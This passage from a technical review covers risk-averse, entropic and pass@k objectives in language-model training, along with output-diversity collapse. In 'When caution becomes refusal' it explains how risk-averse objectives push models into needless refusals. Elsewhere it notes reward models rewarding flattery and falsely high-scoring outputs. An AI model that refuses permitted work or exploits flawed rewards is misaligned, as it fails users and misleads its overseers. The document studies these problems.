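| Risk-averse RLHF trained at 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Blending the outputs of two risk-averse models | 7.20 | 8.54 |
| Best of five risk-averse models | 8.48 | 9.16 |
| Risk-averse RLHF trained at the tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

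The adjustable model nearly matched models trained for each level. The differences between the last three rows are smaller than the variation between runs, so the adjustable model's main advantage is convenience. Training at the level that matters instead of at 90% made a larger difference, raising the average over the worst fifth of answers from 5.57 to 8.58.

On these safety prompts, a model trained at 10% also scored higher than one trained at 90% across the worst 80% of answers. But this test measured only harm, so it couldn't show any loss of helpfulness. In the film-review task, the more cautious model, trained at 10%, averaged 0.79 for positive sentiment over the worst 80% of answers, compared with 0.89 for the one trained at 90%.

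An independent AI judge broadly confirmed the ranking of methods. However, the smallest $\alpha$ used in training was 10%. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers makes up only 1% of the worst tenth, so ordinary poor answers still dominate that average.

### Looking for failures on purpose

A smaller $\alpha$ would focus training on rarer failures but leave most of the samples unused. With $\alpha$ at 1%, a developer must generate 10,000 answers to get 100 to train on, and even those 100 may include none of the rarest failures.

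The method that Zhao and colleagues tested on two-token outputs, called RePULSe, addresses this directly. It trains a second model to produce bad answers that the policy might still give. The second model aims for the distribution

$$b(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-k\,r(x,y)}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $k$ sets how strongly the distribution favours low scores. Suppose a policy's ordinary answers score 2 and its failures score −5. With $k$ at 1, each failure becomes about 1,100 times more common relative to an ordinary answer. A failure with a 1% probability would make up 92% of the samples, but one with a one-in-a-million probability would still make up only 0.1%. Raising $k$ to 2 would increase that to 55%.

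Each training step then trains the policy on its own answers in the usual way and also lowers the probability of the bad answers that the second model has found. The policy keeps learning from good answers, which it wouldn't do if it trained only on the worst ones.

Zhao and colleagues ran larger tests with models of 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, using 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. They compared RePULSe with standard reinforcement learning, with versions that penalise low rewards more heavily, and with a version that looks for bad answers only among the policy's own samples. RePULSe needs about twice as much computation per step, so they gave every method the same number of samples, which meant RePULSe made half as many policy updates.

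It still achieved a better balance between average reward and the frequency of bad answers. In the smaller model, the advantage appeared only when bad answers were already rare. The trained models also seemed more resistant to text strings designed to provoke bad answers, but that test used only ten prompts.

These results depended on training being close to finished. With a weaker KL penalty, where models keep improving for longer, RePULSe fell far behind standard methods that made twice as many updates. The second model also has little to learn from when the original model rarely gives bad answers to begin with, and raising $k$ does not help if the second model never finds an example.

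In these tests, an answer counted as bad if the reward model scored it below −5 or −7. The search therefore cannot find failures that the reward model scores as good answers. The method also leaves the developer with a model trained to behave badly, which could do harm if someone stole or released it.

### Risk across opponents

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) has no reward model. It treats training as a game between two players, scored by the probability that one player's answer beats the other's. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) adds risk aversion to this game. A player concentrates on the opponent's answers that its own answer is least likely to beat, instead of averaging over all of them.

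Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of beating each rival. Another has a 90% chance against three quarters of its rivals and a 10% chance against the rest, for an average of 70%. Ordinary NLHF scores the second answer higher. CVaR over the worst quarter of rivals gives the first answer 60% and the second 10%.

This can favour reliable answers, but it does not recover how much better or worse one answer is than another, because the payoff is still only a chance of winning. The player also averages over its own answers, so the risk aversion applies to the opponents an answer meets, not to the chance of giving a terrible answer.

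Horwitz and colleagues trained language models on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested them against eight opponents. A model won only if an AI judge preferred its answer and a cost model rated it safer. The best risk-averse version won 37.1% of the time on the worst eighth of random prompts, compared with 27.1% for the same method without risk aversion. This version used an exponentially weighted average rather than CVaR.

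The results for CVaR were mixed. With $\alpha$ at 25%, the win rate on the worst quarter of prompts rose by an average of 2 percentage points across four kinds of prompt. With the more cautious setting of 12.5%, it rose by only 0.3 points and fell on two of the four. Each test used only 100 prompts, so the worst eighth contained 12 or 13, and even the ten-point gain is uncertain.

### Mistakes in the worst cases count more

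An objective that gives failures more weight also magnifies the effect of results wrongly scored as failures. Suppose judges' mistakes lead a reward model to score 1% of policy A's results −5 instead of 1. A's average falls by 0.06, from 1 to 0.94. Its CVaR over the worst 5% falls by 1.2, from 1 to −0.2, which is 20 times as much.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, show that CVaR can multiply the weight of an individual result by up to $1/\alpha$. They then study an agent that receives one comparison per round while an adversary secretly reverses some of the labels. The guarantee for their method limits its total regret, the gap between its CVaR and the best achievable, added up over all rounds. When the possible outcomes of each action are known, the main terms are

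$$\frac{d}{s}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}}\;+\;\frac{d\,C}{s\,\alpha}$$

Here $K$ is the number of rounds, $C$ is the largest number of reversed labels, $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward, and $s$ is the smallest slope of the preference curve over the possible scores. Reducing $\alpha$ from 20% to 5% doubles the first term, which comes from ordinary uncertainty, but quadruples the second, which comes from the reversed labels. Large score gaps also weaken the guarantee because they make $s$ small, which is the same reason they take so many comparisons to measure.

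The method limits the damage by giving less weight to comparisons whose features the agent's estimates are still uncertain about, since one false label could change the estimates most there. In a small artificial task with 6,000 rounds, 20 reversed labels and $\alpha$ at 20%, the method's total regret was about 2,600 to 2,700 under four kinds of attack. With equal weight on all comparisons, it was about 5,400 to 5,500.

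The method requires a preset upper limit on the number of reversed labels. In the experiments, ignoring the possibility of attack sometimes gave lower regret, but the agent's confidence range for the true reward became unreliable when many labels were reversed. A real disaster is also likely to have unfamiliar features, so the same protection could reduce the weight given to an honest judge's only report of it.

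### When caution becomes refusal

For a language model, the easiest way to avoid a terrible answer is often to give no useful answer. Suppose a refusal always scores 0, while answering a question scores 2 in 97% of cases and −1 in the other 3%. Answering has a much higher average score, 1.91. At an $\alpha$ of 5%, it also has a higher CVaR than refusing, 0.2 versus 0. But at an $\alpha$ of 4%, the CVaR of answering falls to −0.25, so training on that objective would teach the model to refuse.

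Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a refusal can count as safe while being unhelpful, so they maximise helpfulness within a limit on harm instead of just minimising harm. RAD's CVaR version is less helpful, which suggests that this balance is harder to keep when the limit focuses on the worst answers. Liu and colleagues warn that excessive caution can make a model less helpful and its answers less varied.

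A developer can raise $\alpha$ to avoid needless refusals, but that also gives real disasters less weight. More accurate scores would help with both problems. In the example, a refusal scores 0 whoever is asking, but it may be the worst result of all if the user has symptoms of a stroke and needs to be told to call an ambulance.

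## Training objectives that favour the best outcomes

Risk-averse objectives and comparisons both undercount rare successes, such as policy C's 1% chance of a result worth 1,000. C's advantage over policy A grows if a developer can run each policy many times and keep the best result. In 100 attempts, C has a 63% chance of at least one success, so its best result is worth 634 on average, while A's is still worth 1. Judges who compared the best of 69 or more attempts from each policy would prefer C more than half the time. But they would prefer C just as often if a success were worth 2 instead of 1,000.

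Keeping the best result works only if someone can recognise it and the failed attempts do no harm. Proofs, programs and some scientific searches often meet both conditions. A proof checker can accept one correct proof and reject thousands of wrong ones, and a developer can time many versions of a program and keep the fastest. An agent working on a live customer database can't discard its failed attempts this way.

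### The entropic objective

The entropic objective is an exponentially weighted average of rewards:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective weights the best or the worst results. This $\beta$ is separate from the $\beta$ that sets the strength of the KL penalty.

When $\beta$ is close to 0, the objective is approximately the mean plus $\beta/2$ times the variance, so it approaches the mean. When $\beta$ is large, the highest reward dominates the average inside the logarithm. If that reward is $R_{\max}$ and has probability $p$, then

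$$J_\beta(\pi) \approx R_{\max} - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

The second term is a discount for rarity. This discount shrinks as $\beta$ grows, so the objective approaches the maximum reward. For C at $\beta$ = 0.01, the discount is about 460 and the objective is about 540. When $\beta$ is very negative, the objective approaches the minimum reward instead.

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
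| −0.1 | 1 | −954 | 0.10 |
| Close to 0 (the mean) | 1 | −8.02 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.995 | 540 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.90 | 954 |

A positive $\beta$ gives little weight to policy B's rare disasters. B almost ties with A at $\beta = 0.01$ and ranks above it at $\beta = 0.1$. An objective that favours the best outcomes is therefore unsafe wherever a failed attempt can do serious damage.

The objective can also help training escape a mediocre solution. Suppose a model gives an answer worth 0.6 in 80% of attempts, one worth 0 in 19% and one worth 1 in 1%. If each answer has its own adjustable score, one step of ordinary training makes the best answer rarer, because the common answer is also above average and its score rises more. With $\beta$ at 8, the same step makes the best answer more common.

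*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with 100 possible actions and a policy that started near an action worth 0.6. The policy stayed there when $\beta$ was below 4 and reached the best action, worth 1, when $\beta$ was 4 or more. But the paper also proved that raising $\beta$ beyond some point slows progress towards the best action.

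They then trained language models on mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO solved 26.6% of test problems on one attempt and 45.3% within 32 attempts. With the entropic objective, the figures were 28.6% and 48.3%. GRPO sometimes lowered the success rate over repeated attempts below its level before training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate within 32 attempts fell from 27.9% to 21.0%, although the one-attempt rate rose from 9.9% to 11.8%. For some models, the entropic objective recovered only part of such losses.

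### Training for success in any of k attempts

A developer who plans to make $k$ attempts can train for that number directly. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, its chance of solving it at least once, called pass@k, and the rate at which that chance rises with $p$ are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \frac{d\,\text{pass@}k}{dp} = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With eight attempts, the rate is 7.5 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and 0.0000008 for one it solves 90% of the time. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems.

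For rewards that aren't just pass or fail, the corresponding goal is max@k, the average of the highest reward among $k$ attempts. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) estimates it by taking the highest reward in every subset of $k$ attempts from a larger batch and averaging the results. With eight attempts and $k$ = 4, the best attempt's reward gets 50% of the weight in the estimate, the second best gets 29%, and the worst three get none.

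One of their examples shows why this encourages risk. The reward is $x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and zero beyond 1. The policy chooses an average $x$, and each attempt varies randomly around it. As $k$ grows, the best average moves closer to 1, because more attempts can earn nothing as long as one lands just below 1.

Training Gemma 2 9B to solve mathematics problems within eight attempts instead of one raised its success rate within 16 attempts from 42.6% to 48.4%, but lowered its single-attempt success rate from 22.2% to 20.7%. Starting with a large number of attempts and reducing it during training improved both rates.

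Raising $p$ on a single problem helps both goals, so they never conflict there. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) trace the conflict to interference between problems. A change to the model that helps with a hard problem may hurt on easier ones, and pass@k gives the hard problem more weight.

The estimation method also matters. Walder and Karkhanis's method did worse than GRPO in tests by Jiang and colleagues, who attribute this to the method never giving bad attempts a negative signal. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes an estimator whose signals average zero.

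Learning from rare successes can take many samples. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) proves that training for the best of $k$ attempts can require about $k$ times as many samples as training for the average. It also proves that independent attempts can do worse than attempts that adapt to earlier results. Suppose a safe method gives a reward of 0.5 with probability 90%, and a risky one gives 1 with probability 25%. Using each once gives an average best reward of 0.5875. The average rises to 0.6075 if the model tries the safe method first and repeats it after a failure, because it then takes the risk only when it already has 0.5. In some problems, the gain from adapting is about 24%. To adapt, the model needs only the best reward so far and the reward it has collected in the current attempt, not a full record of its earlier attempts.

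### Learning to Discover at Test Time

A search for one record-breaking solution takes this idea furthest, because the average attempt no longer matters. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes TTT-Discover, a method that continues to train a model on the single problem it is trying to solve. Using the open model gpt-oss-120b, it ran 50 training steps with 512 attempts per step, for about $500 per problem.

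The training goal is the entropic objective without the factor $1/\beta$. Training weights each attempt in proportion to $e^{\beta R}$ and makes attempts with above-average weights more likely. The researchers found it hard to choose a fixed $\beta$ that worked across tasks. A large $\beta$ made training unstable early on, when a few attempts scored far higher than the rest, and a small $\beta$ left almost no signal later, when the remaining improvements were tiny.

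TTT-Discover therefore adjusts $\beta$ for each group of 64 attempts that start from the same point. It raises $\beta$ until the KL divergence between the attempts' shares of the total weight and equal shares reaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Splitting all the weight equally among half the attempts would produce the same divergence.

This rule removes information about the size of reward differences. If 63 attempts earn the same reward and one earns more, that one gets about 31% of the weight whether it is ahead by 1 or by 1,000,000. The loss is acceptable in a search that saves the best solution anyway, but training a policy whose rare successes must be weighed against its ordinary results would require that information.

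The method also starts new attempts from promising earlier solutions. It scores each saved solution by the best result, not the average, of the attempts that started from it. It adds a bonus for high-reward solutions it has not used often, so that the search doesn't keep returning to the same few.

The table compares TTT-Discover with the best results known at the time, and with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model.

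| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Graphics-chip program, H100 (microseconds) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
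| Graphics-chip program, A100 (microseconds) | 4,532 | – | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| AtCoder geometry contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

It also outscored every entry in a second programming contest and improved a method for removing noise from measurements of single cells. It matched the best known results for packing circles into a square, but did not clearly beat the best human program in another chip competition.

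To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed or replaced them one at a time on the H100 task.

| Training goal | Reuse of earlier solutions | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adjusted β | Full method | 1,203 |
| Entropic, β fixed at 2 | Full method | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Full method | 1,986 |
| No training | Full method | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adjusted β | Simpler rule | 1,329 |
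| Entropic, adjusted β | None | 5,274 |
| Average reward | None | 5,329 |

Reuse made the largest difference. The entropic objective was barely better than the average reward without reuse, but cut the best time by 39% with it. This is good evidence that reuse and the entropic objective work well together, although it comes from single runs on one task, and more tuning might have improved the other versions.

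The method requires a reward that a program can calculate and that rises gradually with quality. Even then, the reward may not measure what people want. A biologist who reviewed the single-cell work warned that better test scores might not lead to new biological insights. Training for the maximum reward will also reinforce outputs whose rewards are falsely high, so the program has to score outputs reliably.

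### Rewarding attempts where the model is uncertain

Searches of this kind can still settle on one approach too early. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (Riaz, Umer and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for attempts in areas the model has not yet learned. It trains five sets of small adjustments to the same model and measures how much the resulting versions disagree about each next token.

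Disagreement between versions is more informative than uncertainty within one. If all five versions give two tokens a 50% chance each, the choice may be arbitrary, and there is no bonus. If some versions are sure of one token and the rest are sure of the other, the model still has something to learn. The method averages the disagreement over the most uncertain 7% of tokens, since most of a program is routine. Another term in the training objective keeps the versions different. Without it, their disagreement almost vanished within two passes of training.

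The researchers compared this method with TTT-Discover on four mathematics problems, using an 8-billion-parameter model. The new method's best solution was better on three problems and slightly worse on the fourth. By the end, 82% to 93% of TTT-Discover's correct solutions to each problem used the same general approach, while the new method was still using at least three approaches. On one problem, the new method took 12 steps to reach a solution quality that TTT-Discover reached after 189.

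These were short searches, with 384 attempts and one run per problem. On the first autocorrelation inequality, the new method reached a bound of about 1.561, much worse than the 1.505 TTT-Discover achieved with an 8-billion-parameter model and far more attempts. The experiments don't show whether the bonus still helps in a long search.

### How training narrows the range of answers

A model with less variety can win more single comparisons and still be worse at producing something exceptional. Suppose the quality of one model's stories follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while another's has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first model wins 84% of comparisons between single stories. But its best story out of 100 averages 1.5, compared with 2.5 for the second.

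Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found a similar trade-off in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. Another AI model judged stories from the fully trained versions better than the original model's more than 97% of the time. But the variety in meaning among 16 stories for the same prompt fell by 63%.

Preference training caused only part of the loss. The table gives the change at each stage, averaged over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the original model's variety.

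| Version | Imitating examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

Think was trained on the answers of only two other models and lost most of its variety before any preference training. Instruct was trained on a wider range of sources and lost more during DPO. This difference partly reconciles the results with an earlier study described in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), in which imitation preserved variety and DPO reduced it. The effect of each stage depends on the data and on how much variety remains when the stage begins.

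Some of the loss of diversity is desirable, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this effect by counting only correct answers on tasks with checkable answers. On one programming test, 38% of the loss remained, and on a test of following instructions, 83% remained.

Judges may also contribute by preferring familiar text, a tendency called typicality bias. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) reviews research that identifies this bias as a widespread cause of repetitive answers. It also cites a study that traced the recurring names, settings and professions in AI-written stories to preference data rather than the original training text.

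Even a weak bias can have a large effect. Suppose judges choose the more familiar of two equally good stories 62% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.5. If the starting model is equally likely to write either story and the KL penalty has a coefficient of 0.1, RLHF makes the familiar story more than 100 times as likely as the other.

Better judges would not remove the problem entirely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward favours outcomes that are already common. Suppose a model produces one correct proof in 60% of its attempts, another equally correct proof in 30%, and wrong proofs in the rest. If each proof has its own adjustable score, training raises the first proof's score twice as fast as the second's because the model produces it twice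 as often.

The same pattern appears in AI-generated research ideas, even when a computer can test them. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a model proposed ways to improve AI training and earned rewards based on the results of running them. The average reward rose, but the best reward did not, and the model ended up proposing mostly two ideas. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) also describes research agents that settle on a few kinds of change to their code, even though their rewards come from running it.

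### Methods meant to preserve variety

Some methods change the preference data or the loss. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes one that favours variety among the answers that judges prefer, and another that lets equally good answers tie instead of forcing a winner. Its own method is meant to preserve several successful ways for an agent to do a task. Recording a tie avoids teaching the model a false difference, but it doesn't give extra credit to an exceptional answer.

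Other methods work on the model before or after preference training. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) trains the original model on more creative writing before reinforcement learning, then adds back some of the changes that taught it to follow instructions. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) trains on text with the creative passages marked, so the model learns where to vary its writing. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, reset selected layers of a finished model to their original values. They report much more variety with little loss of quality in creative writing, open questions and reasoning, across three model families.

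The easiest method changes only the prompt. In verbalized sampling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, a user asks for several answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't fix the loss of variety on their own. But the only change they tested was turning off the model's written reasoning, so their result doesn't rule out methods like verbalized sampling.

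More variety is useful only if some of the additional answers are good and someone can pick out the best one. The Olmo model trained only by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of the original model's variety in stories, but beat that model only about half the time.

### When the selector learns from comparisons

To judge writing and many research ideas, a developer may have to use a reward model instead of a checker. If the reward model learned from comparisons, the entropic objective can't restore the magnitudes missing from its scores. Suppose the reward model scores policy C's successes 5 instead of 1,000. C's average score is then 0.05, and C overtakes A only when $\beta$ is above about 1.05. With the true values, the developer could choose C on its average alone.

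A large $\beta$ doesn't help distinguish a breakthrough from an impressive mistake either. Suppose policy D never produces anything of value, but 1% of its answers look so convincing that the reward model scores them 5. C and D then have identical scores at every $\beta$, and taking the best of many attempts doesn't separate them.

The selector may also reject the unusual answers that other methods preserve. If judges prefer familiar text and the reward model learns that preference, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 varied stories may return one of the most conventional. Reward models can exaggerate preferences for superficial features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that such features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained reward models and −0.12 with those of people, so the models favoured features that people slightly disliked.

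Replacing the reward model with a vote among the language model's own answers is worse for rare successes. In one such method, an answer earns a reward only if it matches the most common one. *ETTRL* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that on hard competition problems, the most common answer was often wrong and often made up less than 10% of early attempts. The language model could then become confident in the wrong answer and stop exploring. *ETTRL* reduced this problem by rewarding uncertain answers less strongly, but a correct answer that appears once in 64 attempts still loses the vote.
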